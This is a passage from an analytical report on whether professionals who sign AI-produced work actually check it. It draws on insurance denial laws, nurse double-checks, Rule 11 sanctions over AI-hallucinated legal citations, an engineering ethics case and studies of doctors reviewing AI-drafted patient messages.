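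State legislators have begun to require more than a signature. In Arizona, a medical director already had to sign any refusal of advance approval on medical grounds, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175*, the official summary of a 2025 law. Since 1 July 2026, the medical director must also review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The new duty also covers refusals to pay for care a patient has already received, the kind of refusal that PxDx produced.

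*Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) lists Arizona among four states that passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2025. Maryland's law requires insurers to open their AI tools to state inspection and audit. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) lists seven more states, some of which require less of the reviewer than Arizona does. Iowa, for example, only bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for refusing, delaying or downgrading a request, and an insurer might argue that a doctor's click satisfies this.

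Utah's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is more demanding. It will require health professionals to reach their own medical judgement, separate from any AI recommendation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Independent judgement is hard to prove from a signature, and Arizona's law sets no minimum time for a review. But because the law requires individual review, a doctor who signs 50 refusals unread violates it even if every refusal is correct. The insurer's computer records could show that this happened, but regulators will have to ask for them. Regulators also can't enforce the law for every health plan, because federal law on employee benefits overrides many state rules for plans that employers fund themselves.

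### When two nurses sign for one medicine

Day and the other medical directors usually saw the nurse's recommendation before deciding. Research on hospital nurses suggests that knowing the first person's answer can make a second check much less useful. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines and sign for them. The second nurse may work out the answer alone, which is called an independent check, or may already know the first nurse's answer, which is called a primed check.

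Suppose a doctor orders 60 mg of a drug for a child. The syrup contains 20 mg per ml, so the correct dose is 3 ml. A nurse misreads the strength as 10 mg per ml and measures out 6 ml, twice the correct dose. If the nurse asks a colleague, "60 mg at 10 per ml, so that's 6 ml?", the colleague can confirm the arithmetic and sign. A colleague who works out the dose from the order and the bottle should get 3 ml and notice the mistake.

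In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Reviewers then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors, without knowing which doses the nurses had double-checked.

The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of these checks (1%) were independent, while 92.5% were primed. The required checks reduced the odds of an error by an estimated 11%, but this effect was not significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. The study had too few independent checks to show how well those work. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

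Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and they did so for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses than for the rest, and the errors that did occur were potentially less serious. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they asked for because something worried them, or the nurses who ask for a second check may be more careful.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of nurses on children's wards, reports that a rule requiring two nurses to sign had led to primed checks that were "performative at best". Nurses were short of time, and some saw no point in working out a dose that hadn't changed for days. They were often right about that dose, which made the habit easy to form.

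*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of the research, recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and finish their own check before looking at the first nurse's. Evidence that double-checking reduces errors is limited, though. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies of varying quality, only three of them randomised trials.

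Countersigners in medicine are usually primed, because they receive finished work. A medical director could check independently by reading the patient's request and deciding on it before seeing the nurse's recommendation, but this would be hard to do in four minutes.

### What an unread signature can still do

Countersigning can be useful even if the signer leaves most items unread. A supervisor who reads one note in ten, chosen at random, and discusses any mistakes with the trainee gives the trainee a reason to write all ten carefully. Georgia has a similar rule for nurse practitioners. According to the insurer Great American Insurance Group, the supervising doctor has to review only 10% of patient records, except where the nurse practitioner ordered controlled drugs or the patient had a bad outcome. This rule is more realistic than one that makes doctors claim to have reviewed everything.

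A countersignature also establishes who is responsible. A patient who is harmed can hold a senior doctor to account, and a trainee knows whose approval they need. This can be useful even if the doctor didn't read the note, but it mostly helps after something has gone wrong.

The signer can also object. A therapist who is worried about a home care plan can phone the doctor, who can change the orders or refuse to sign. But something has to prompt the doctor to look at the right plan, and the CMS-485 does little to help. The signer must also be free to act on what they find, which was difficult for Day at Cigna, and must act in time. A supervisor who co-signs a note after the patient has gone home can correct the record but may be too late to change the treatment.

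## Has the duty to sign made lawyers check AI-written filings?

The duty to sign has not reliably made lawyers check AI-written filings. Many American lawyers have filed AI-written briefs without looking up the citations, which breaks a duty that federal courts have attached to the signature since 1983. An invented case is unusually good evidence that the lawyer didn't check, because looking it up would reveal the problem within minutes, whereas a mistake in a building plan can survive a careful check. It is much harder to say how often lawyers skip the check, because researchers have counted the people who got caught but not the filings that AI helped to write.

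### What a lawyer's signature certifies

*Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs signatures in federal civil cases. A lawyer who signs and files a document certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its factual claims have evidence or probably will after further investigation. The lawyer also certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. If a client has a lawyer, judges can't fine the client for a baseless legal argument, so any fine falls on the lawyer or the firm.

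Before 1983, lawyers certified only that they had read the document and believed there was "good ground to support it", and judges could discipline them for wilful violations. The 1983 version added the duty of reasonable inquiry. Kritzer and Zemans point out in *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation* that this replaced a test of what the lawyer knew with a test of what the lawyer should have known, which is a negligence standard. The new version also required judges to impose a sanction whenever they found a violation, usually an order to pay the other side's legal costs.

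Judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions in three reported cases between 1938 and 1976 and in 379 between 1983 and 1989. Published decisions are a distorted sample, since two federal districts produced 38% of them, but an increase that large must be real.

### Did lawyers investigate more?

Many lawyers said they checked their filings. Hess (1992), in *Rule 11 Practice in Federal and State Court*, surveyed lawyers in Spokane, Washington, and compared their answers with two earlier surveys, one in Northern California and one in the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

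| Lawyers who reported more inquiry before filing because of Rule 11 | Eastern Washington | Northern California | Third Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own inquiry into the facts | 71% | 46% | 44% |
| Their own inquiry into the law | 62% | 33% | 35% |
| Their opponents' inquiry into the facts | 40% | 59% | 24% |
| Their opponents' inquiry into the law | 31% | 36% | 18% |

The Washington figures come from 41 lawyers who worked mainly in federal court, and fewer than half of the lawyers Hess contacted replied. Lawyers also have a reason to say they prepare carefully. Those in Washington and the Third Circuit reported far less improvement in their opponents than in themselves, which looks like self-flattery, although the Californians reported more improvement in their opponents than in themselves.

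Hess had a better comparison within Spokane. The state court there had a rule nearly identical to the federal one, but in 1990 its judges granted only 8% of requests for sanctions, while the federal judges granted 29%. Among 247 lawyers who worked mainly in the state court, 49% reported more inquiry into the facts, compared with 71% of the federal group. This is consistent with lawyers checking more where judges punish more. But the federal lawyers were less likely than the state lawyers to say that frivolous filings had declined (38% against 49%), so it isn't clear that the extra work kept bad filings out of court.

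Kritzer and Zemans had a much larger sample. In 1991 they sent questionnaires to 4,496 federal litigators, three-quarters of whom replied, and analysed the 2,421 who practised mainly in one of 11 districts. Over the previous year, 7.7% had been in a case that ended in sanctions. But 29.7% had changed something in a case because they were worried about Rule 11, even though neither the judge nor the other side had mentioned it. The threat evidently affected many lawyers who never faced a sanction. However, the question grouped extra research with dropping a claim or filing in state court, so the 29.7% figure doesn't show how many lawyers checked their filings more carefully.

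Judges were lukewarm about Rule 11 as a deterrent to groundless litigation. In a survey of 564 federal judges reported in the Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991), about 41% of those who answered thought the problem had eased since 1983, and about 43% thought it hadn't changed. Only 23% rated Rule 11 sanctions "very effective", while 51% gave that rating to prompt rulings on motions to dismiss. A judge ruling on such a motion assesses the document itself and doesn't have to determine how carefully its author prepared.

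### Disputes, abandoned claims and a softer rule

Critics of the 1983 rule complained about the extra briefs and hearings over requests for sanctions, which lawyers called satellite litigation. The Federal Judicial Center found such disputes in only 2% to 3% of cases, but almost all the judges said that at least some requests were groundless, and 31% said many or most were. Half said a request usually made the opposing lawyers more quarrelsome. In Spokane's federal court, judges granted 17% of the requests made from 1984 to 1990, and 63% of the federal lawyers agreed that colleagues used the rule to harass and intimidate opponents.

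The critics also feared that the rule would deter good claims along with bad ones. The rule allowed good-faith arguments for changing the law, such as asking a court to abandon an old precedent, but a lawyer couldn't be sure that a particular judge would accept the argument as one made in good faith. In Hess's federal group, 11% said they had become less willing to argue for changes in the law, and 23% had left out a claim or defence that they believed had merit. Kritzer and Zemans found that 18.3% of lawyers had turned away a client, advised against a lawsuit or recommended settling within the past year, mainly because of the rule.

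Only 5% of judges thought the rule had held back the development of the law, but they are poorly placed to know because they never see the claims that lawyers decide not to file.

In 1993, amendments to the rule made sanctions optional again and limited them to what was necessary for deterrence. They also created a "safe harbour" that gives a lawyer 21 days after receiving an opponent's motion for sanctions to withdraw or correct the offending document. The motion can succeed only if the lawyer refuses. Judges can still raise a violation on their own initiative.

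If mandatory sanctions had been restraining careless lawyers, groundless filings should have increased after 1993, when sanctions stopped being mandatory. *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (Shapard, Cort and colleagues, 1995) found that 68% of judges saw no change in the problem, 14% said it had shrunk, and 9% said it had grown. Only 22% wanted mandatory sanctions back. The survey came only 18 months after the change, so lawyers may still have been following habits they formed under the stricter rule. Judges still favored the 1993 version in the Federal Judicial Center's 2005 survey, *United States District Judges' Experiences and Views Concerning Rule 11*, in which 87% preferred it and 5% preferred the 1983 rule.

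### Mata v. Avianca

AI chatbots can invent a court case and cite it convincingly, with names, a court and a page number. The first famous example came from a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for the passenger, used ChatGPT to research a brief opposing the airline's motion to dismiss. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases it cited.

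At least six of those cases didn't exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly through "conscious avoidance", another name for wilful blindness.

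Castel needed no new law about AI to do this. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his explanation that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", so the brief broke the promise LoDuca made under Rule 11 when he signed it.

Invented citations are a good test of that promise because the conditions favour deterrence. The rule names a signer and spells out the duty, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look for mistakes and can look up a case with very little effort. Because errors are likely to be traced and checking takes little effort, the checking inequality implies that even a modest sanction should persuade lawyers to check.

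### Two thousand cases and no denominator

The number of known AI hallucination cases has instead grown quickly. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded 149 in Charlotin's database in early June 2025 and 690 by 16 December. Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had found 1,455 by 17 May 2026, and Hicks put the total at more than 2,000 in November 2026. The database therefore grew by about three cases a day from June to December 2025 and about five a day from then until May 2026.

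Charlotin's database covers cases from around the world, but generally only those in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. If a lawyer notices a fake citation and quietly corrects it, or nobody notices it at all, the case never enters the database. Other counts use looser rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 in October 2026 by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

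None of these counts comes with a denominator. Social Science Space described the 719 cases then in the database as a drop in the ocean of American litigation. The count could also rise even as lawyers become more careful. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, and one in 1,000 contains an invented case. Courts could find 100 such filings. If lawyers file a million two years later and one in 2,000 contains an invented case, courts could find 500, five times as many, even though the error rate has halved.

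AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase in users is far too small to explain a count that grew almost tenfold in 11 months, but each user may also be using AI for many more documents, which the survey didn't measure. Summer associates also tend to work at large firms, which rarely appear among the known cases.

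Courts and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting fakes. eDiscovery Today doubted this because people hadn't also found many older cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument isn't very strong, since few people have a reason to recheck the briefs in a closed lawsuit. Better detection would mostly turn up new cases, which fits the estimate in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) that about 90% of the 712 decisions known at the time were from 2025.

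Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. They sign their filings too, and Rule 11 applies to them, but they have no law licence to lose and often no access to a good legal research database. Their mistakes are therefore little evidence of whether professional liability works.

Even so, every lawyer in the database who cited a nonexistent case had signed the filing without looking the case up. There are enough of these lawyers to show that a signature, a clear duty and a watchful opponent don't guarantee scrutiny. Researchers could find out how often lawyers skip this check by looking up every citation in a random sample of recent filings, including the citations nobody challenged.

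### Which lawyers got caught

The best analysis of the lawyers is Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, which examines 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, decided from June 2023 to early October 2025. Another 160 American cases involved people without lawyers. The 114 cases involved 129 firms and other legal offices, of which 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers.

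Small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so they would make up most of the list even if every firm were equally careless. The list therefore can't show that small firms check less without the number of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size. There are still good reasons to expect a difference. A solo lawyer often has nobody else to read a draft, and may not be able to afford a full legal database. The lawyers in the Avianca case blamed their limited access to federal cases for their use of ChatGPT.

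ChatGPT was also the most common tool in Pfefferkorn's sample, appearing in 18 of the 34 cases that named a tool. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people caught had mostly used chatbots. But six of the 34 cases involved AI tools from Westlaw and three involved tools from LexisNexis, the two companies whose databases lawyers normally use to check citations.

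Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and courts criticized one of them in four cases within 30 days. These repeat cases may not show that deterrence failed, because a court can take weeks or months to rule on a brief, and some of these lawyers could have filed the later documents before anyone objected to the first. Repeat cases would be much better evidence if the database recorded each document's filing date as well as the date of the ruling.

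### Would larger sanctions help?

Some judges have imposed much heavier penalties than the $5,000 in the Avianca case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge penalized a California lawyer for fictitious and inaccurate citations in three filings in a Massachusetts insurance dispute. The judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Losing a client could easily cost more than the payment. Other penalties have stayed small, and Social Science Space described the sanctions on lawyers as relatively moderate so far.

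The count kept rising as these sanctions accumulated, though it might have risen faster without them. Experience from the 1980s and 1990s suggests that sanctions have a modest effect at best. Lawyers said they inquired more when sanctions became mandatory, and few judges noticed any harm when sanctions became optional again.

A larger fine also gives lawyers no reason to check if they believe AI tools never invent cases. In many of Pfefferkorn's cases, the lawyer hadn't understood that the tools can get things wrong. That misunderstanding was easier to excuse in 2023 than it is now, after three years of embarrassing headlines, so fines may work better on the lawyers who still don't check. They are unlikely to work on a lawyer who knows the risk but is too overworked to check.

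Courts could punish fake citations severely without discouraging many legitimate claims, so the old objection to heavy sanctions hardly applies. The 1983 rule frightened some lawyers out of making good arguments because judges can reasonably disagree about whether an argument for changing the law is frivolous. But whether a cited case exists is a question of fact, and nobody needs an invented case to make a novel argument.

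The 21-day safe harbour weakens the incentive to check. If the opponent is the first to notice a fake citation and responds with a motion for sanctions, the lawyer can escape that motion by withdrawing the brief. A cynical lawyer could therefore let the other side do the checking. This is risky because the judge may also notice and can act without a motion.

### Promising that the cases exist

Courts have also responded by making signers promise more. In February 2026, Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026) ordered anyone who used generative AI to prepare a filing to disclose that use on the document and certify that they had "independently reviewed and verified" its facts, legal authorities and citations. Other Florida courts had their own versions of this requirement.

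On 28 May, the Florida Supreme Court replaced this patchwork with a single rule. Under its *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a court filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Judges can sanction filings that don't meet this standard, and the ABA Journal lists reprimands, dismissal and payment of legal fees among the possible penalties. New York adopted a similar rule at about the same time. Lawyers and parties there who plan to use AI must understand its limits and make sure their filings contain no fictitious authorities, according to *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (Black, 2026).

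Much of this repeats what lawyers had already promised. LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026) notes that Florida lawyers were already certifying that they accepted responsibility for the document and had followed the court's rules. A lawyer who ignored that promise may well ignore a second one. Pfefferkorn predicted that some lawyers would certify that they knew AI was unreliable and then file an AI-tainted brief anyway.

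The new wording does extend the promise about citations to people without lawyers. It is also stricter than the federal rule, because a statement that the authorities exist is false if one of them doesn't, however reasonable the lawyer's inquiry was. That brings it closer to strict liability, although judges can still choose whether to impose a sanction. The wording also specifies exactly which mistake the signer should look for, which helped a little in the simulated flight experiment described earlier.

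Unlike another promise, the circuit's disclosure requirement could have raised the chance of getting caught, because judges and opponents who know that a brief was written with AI have a reason to look up its citations. But that only works if people admit to using AI, and the careless have the most reason not to. Disclosure also becomes less useful as AI becomes routine in legal work, because a label on nearly every filing doesn't help anyone decide which ones to check.

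Florida's rule is too new for anyone to know its effect. A state-wide rule with a clear starting date would be fairly easy to study if someone measured the share of filings with invented citations before and after that date, both in that state and in one without such a rule.

### Letting software look up the citations

Courts could also check the citations themselves. American citations follow a standard pattern that gives the volume and page where a decision appears. Software can extract each citation from a brief, look it up in a database, and compare the case names. The citation for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented cases in the Avianca brief, led to an unrelated decision, so comparing the names would have exposed it.

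Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, already builds free tools that compare AI's work with real court records, and Charlotin has developed a reference checker that detects hallucinations. A court could run such a tool on every document as it arrives and send doubtful citations back to the lawyer or list them for the judge. This would catch an invented case whether or not the signer feared Rule 11, and it would protect people without lawyers from their own mistakes.

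An automated citation check could flag real cases, because no database contains every decision. A person would therefore have to review the flagged citations before a court accused anyone of inventing them. The check could also miss fake cases if it searched only for their names, because those names can appear in genuine records when judges quote the cases to condemn them. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases have chosen to represent these fake cases.

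A more serious limitation is that a real case may not support the argument it is cited for. The UNC Law Library cites tests in which AI tools built for legal research gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time, including answers that misdescribed a genuine source. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing didn't exist. The lawyer's corrected version removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed what the courts had decided. The lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

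The cases in that filing were all real, so checking that they exist would not have caught the error. Florida's promise might cover such an error, depending on how judges interpret "accurately cited", but someone would still have to read the decisions to find one. Automatic checking could make this kind of error more common. A lawyer who looks up a case by hand may notice that the draft misstates it. If software has already confirmed that all 30 cases in a brief exist, the lawyer may never open them.

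## Can a professional check the AI-produced work they sign for?

A professional can check AI-produced work, but usually not as fast as AI produces it. An employee who had to sign 400 AI-written documents in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. At 250 words a minute, that is enough time to read 300 words but not to look anything up.

A ten-minute check would be much better, but the signer would only have time for 48 of the 400 documents. Suppose 5% of the 400, or 20 documents, contain an error. A signer who skims them all and catches 20% of the errors finds four and signs 16 documents with errors. A signer who carefully checks 48 random documents and catches 80% of the errors in them finds about two, and signs about 18 documents with errors.

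A higher penalty can't fix this, because the signer already spends the whole day checking. A higher penalty might make them refuse to sign more than 48 documents a day. The employer would then need nine signers instead of one and lose much of what it hoped to save by using AI.

### What changes when AI writes the draft

Signers were given more work than they could check even before AI could write, as when Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches. But AI drafts can also be harder to check than a colleague's, because they are fluent whether or not they are right. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the computer scientist Sarah Preum says, "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." A trainee's clumsy writing, by contrast, often warns a supervisor that the trainee did not understand the task.

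A signer can ask a trainee which parts of a draft they were unsure about, and the trainee may have met the patient or visited the site. An AI system can answer questions too, but it has only the information that somebody gave it. Its explanation may also sound plausible without matching how it produced the draft.

As drafts improve, checking them feels less worthwhile. A signer who finds an error in every tenth document regularly sees that checking is useful. If only one document in 500 contains an error, a signer who checks 48 a day will find an error about once every two weeks at best.

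The signer may also be unable to do the work themselves. Sometimes this doesn't matter, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 is 8,633, but few people could factor 8,633 in their head. A treatment plan has no such easy check, and a signer who couldn't have written it may not know where it is likely to go wrong.

### One engineer, two reviews

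The ethics board of the engineers' society NSPE considered both a careful and a careless check of AI-produced work in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer has to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and produce plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts has retired, so the engineer uses AI software to draft the report and an AI drafting tool they have never used before to produce the plans.

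The engineer checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gives the plans only a cursory review and makes a few adjustments to suit the site. The client then notices that some dimensions don't line up and that safety features required by local regulations are missing.

The board held that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control, which the society's code requires of anything an engineer seals. It compared the engineer's review to checking an intern's draft. But it found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans, so sealing them was unethical.

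The board did find other faults. The engineer had put the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission, and had left out technical citations. The board encouraged engineers to consider telling clients when AI plays a significant role, but found no general duty to do so.

The ruling seems sensible, but it doesn't fit well with the definition of responsible charge NSPE uses, under which reviewing finished documents isn't enough. The engineer began both tasks in much the same way, by giving the client's information to an AI tool. The tasks differed mainly in how carefully the engineer checked the result. The board seems to have considered how closely the engineer checked the work as much as how involved the engineer was in producing it.

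The two may be consistent because the AI software did different jobs. The engineer had monitored the site for more than a year, so the report may have needed mostly writing. The plans required engineering decisions about layouts and specifications, and the drafting tool made many of them. If that is the difference, even a week of careful checking might not have put the engineer in responsible charge of the plans. The board didn't have to decide this, because the engineer's review was so brief.

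The board also inferred that the review was inadequate partly from the mistakes the client found. If the tool had happened to get everything right, probably nobody would have noticed how little the engineer had checked.

### Can an engineer take charge of a design that AI drafts?

The board answered that engineers should direct AI much as they direct an intern, by setting out guidelines and constraints, challenging its recommendations, and accepting a design only once they understand it.

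In the earlier example of an office floor with one room for a heavy paper archive, an engineer could give the tool the archive's weight, approve the layout it suggests, then review the beams and finally the connections between them. This would keep the engineer involved from conception to completion and give them a chance to catch a change like the one to the rods at the Hyatt Regency before it became hard to find in a finished set of drawings.

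An engineer can meet the rule only by working in stages, which gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive. If a tool turns a one-page brief into complete drawings in ten minutes, the engineer has no development process to take part in. They can only review the finished drawings, and the definition does not accept that alone.

The ethics board has dealt with new design tools before. About 35 years ago, it allowed engineers to seal documents produced with computer-aided design systems if they had prepared the documents themselves or directed the engineers who did. It later considered a CD-ROM advertised as letting people who had never designed a highway do so by pointing and clicking. The board decided that an engineer with no experience in this kind of work couldn't ethically use the disc to offer design and construction services.

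### What licensing boards and insurers ask for

State licensing boards differ in how much involvement they expect. Under strict AI guidelines from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), engineers must supervise the work in progress as well as review the final product. They must also "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program", and should keep detailed records of what went into the AI system and what came out.

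This last requirement helps ensure that the signer understands the work, but it could prevent some of the most valuable uses of AI. Suppose a tool compares 10,000 designs for a roof truss and picks the lightest one that meets the building code. An engineer couldn't repeat that search by hand, but could use ordinary structural software to confirm that the chosen truss is strong enough. It isn't clear whether that check would count as reproducing the output.

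Texas asks less of engineers. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) tells them to review AI outputs for completeness and accuracy, and to use AI only for work they are competent to do. It doesn't ask them to take part while the tool produces the design, though the state's usual rules on sealing still apply.

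In 2025, NCEES, the national council of these licensing boards, adopted a position on AI that calls for engineers to perform "independent checks" on AI outputs and to document the methods, data and assumptions behind them. This requires more than a quick review, and the nurses in the medication study rarely met that standard. The position isn't binding by itself. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed it on to the state's engineers in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law.

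Boards are still working out how to enforce this. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, suggests that investigators ask whether an engineer used AI, and also whether it was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly, and whether someone supervised it. Cornett recommends that firms use AI for administrative tasks before they use it on anything they seal. The executive director of the Florida Board of Professional Engineers (2025) wrote that AI and other changes were transforming engineering in ways the state's rules weren't designed to handle.

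Insurers may ask for evidence of checking before regulators do. NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025) reports on a survey of companies that insure engineers and architects. Most underwriters weren't yet considering AI when deciding whom to insure, but they had begun to ask how firms supervise and review AI-assisted work. The insurers also said that mistakes from insufficient oversight had become a common cause of claims large enough to exhaust a policy. They linked the problem to staff turnover, which is similar to the loss of a mentor in Case 24-2.

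Some insurers may stop covering AI mistakes altogether. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers professionals' mistakes. The exclusion also applies to losses from failing to recognise that someone else's content came from AI. It is unclear how widely insurers will adopt such exclusions, and some may instead cover AI for a higher premium.

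An exclusion would strengthen the signer's incentive to check. In the earlier example, losing insurance that covered 90% of the loss would raise the benefit of checking from $20 to $200. But the exclusion would also leave less money to compensate people harmed by a bad design, and give engineers a reason to hide their use of AI.

### Dangerous mistakes in messages to patients

Doctors have had to review AI-written drafts on a large scale, because many health systems now use AI to suggest replies to patients' online messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch mistakes in these drafts. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports, they asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-generated replies in a simulation. Four contained significant errors:

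- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor caught all four. Five flagged the mistake about the child with ketoacidosis. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

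Between 35% and 45% of doctors sent the flawed messages unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each flawed message without correcting the error. A hospital that counted edits as proof of checking would have given those doctors credit even though they missed the error.

The study was small, and no real patients were at risk. The figures also don't show how many of the doctors would have missed the child's condition if they had written the reply themselves. Because the researchers planted the errors, the quality of the AI model matters less than it might seem. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't make doctors better at spotting the rest. It could make them worse, since the researchers suggested that the large number of sound drafts may have made the doctors less careful.

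Doctors in real clinics seem much more selective. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 clinicians in a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024, and reports that they used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found the same reluctance in other trials in working clinics, where clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts they used.

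This is partly reassuring. Drafts that doctors ignore can't hurt anyone, but doctors can ignore a draft without checking it closely. The dangerous drafts are the ones that look good enough to use, and most of the doctors in the simulation evidently thought the stomach bug reply was good enough.

Careful review also uses up much of the time AI is supposed to save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. If 20 seconds is 7%, a reply normally takes nearly five minutes, so doctors who used a draft still spent more than four minutes on each one. Spending that long is much better than just clicking "send", but the hospital gains little.

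The Dartmouth researchers went further and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. They compared AI drafts with real replies, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. According to Patient Care Online (2026), the team's own drafting method reduced the editing needed by 26%. Better drafts may therefore save more time, if doctors don't respond by reading them less carefully.

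### The legal risk of disagreeing with AI

A doctor who does check an AI system's work may conclude that it is wrong. Research on radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, suggests that the law could make it risky to act on that conclusion. Bernstein and colleagues described hypothetical lawsuits to more than 1,300 members of the public, who acted as jurors. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results:

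| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | nearly 75% |

Jurors blamed the radiologist most when the AI had been right, even though the radiologist made the same mistake every time. A stored AI finding raises q in the deterrence inequality because anyone who investigates later can see what the radiologist overruled. That gives radiologists a good reason to look again before rejecting a warning, but also a reason to accept warnings they still believe are false. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this caution leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

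The Penn State article describes a follow-up experiment with 282 people. In both versions of the case, the AI flagged the scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly found no bleeding. When the radiologist had looked only once, after seeing the AI's result, nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care. The share was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the result and again afterwards.

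These jurors gave the radiologist credit for an independent check, even though it failed. That is encouraging if liability is meant to reward scrutiny, because a hospital's computer system can easily record whether a radiologist reached a conclusion before the AI result appeared. But the experiment can't show whether a second reading catches more bleeding, and reading every scan twice takes time.

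The advantage of agreeing with AI extends beyond American juries. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 248 German physicians, along with ordinary adults in Germany and the United States, to judge a doctor who had harmed a cancer patient with the wrong dose of chemotherapy. German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so physicians' opinions matter more there than the public's. When the AI system had recommended the standard dose, the German physicians rated a doctor who accepted the advice 6.03 out of 7 for reasonableness, and one who rejected it 5.31.

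This comparison isn't quite fair to the doctor who disagreed with the AI, because that doctor also departed from standard care. The cases in which the AI recommended an unusual dose are more informative. Participants judged doctors about equally reasonable whether they followed this advice or gave the standard dose. American adults rated an unusual dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it (5.16) than when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice (4.74). AI advice therefore seems to protect a doctor who follows it, even when it departs from standard care.

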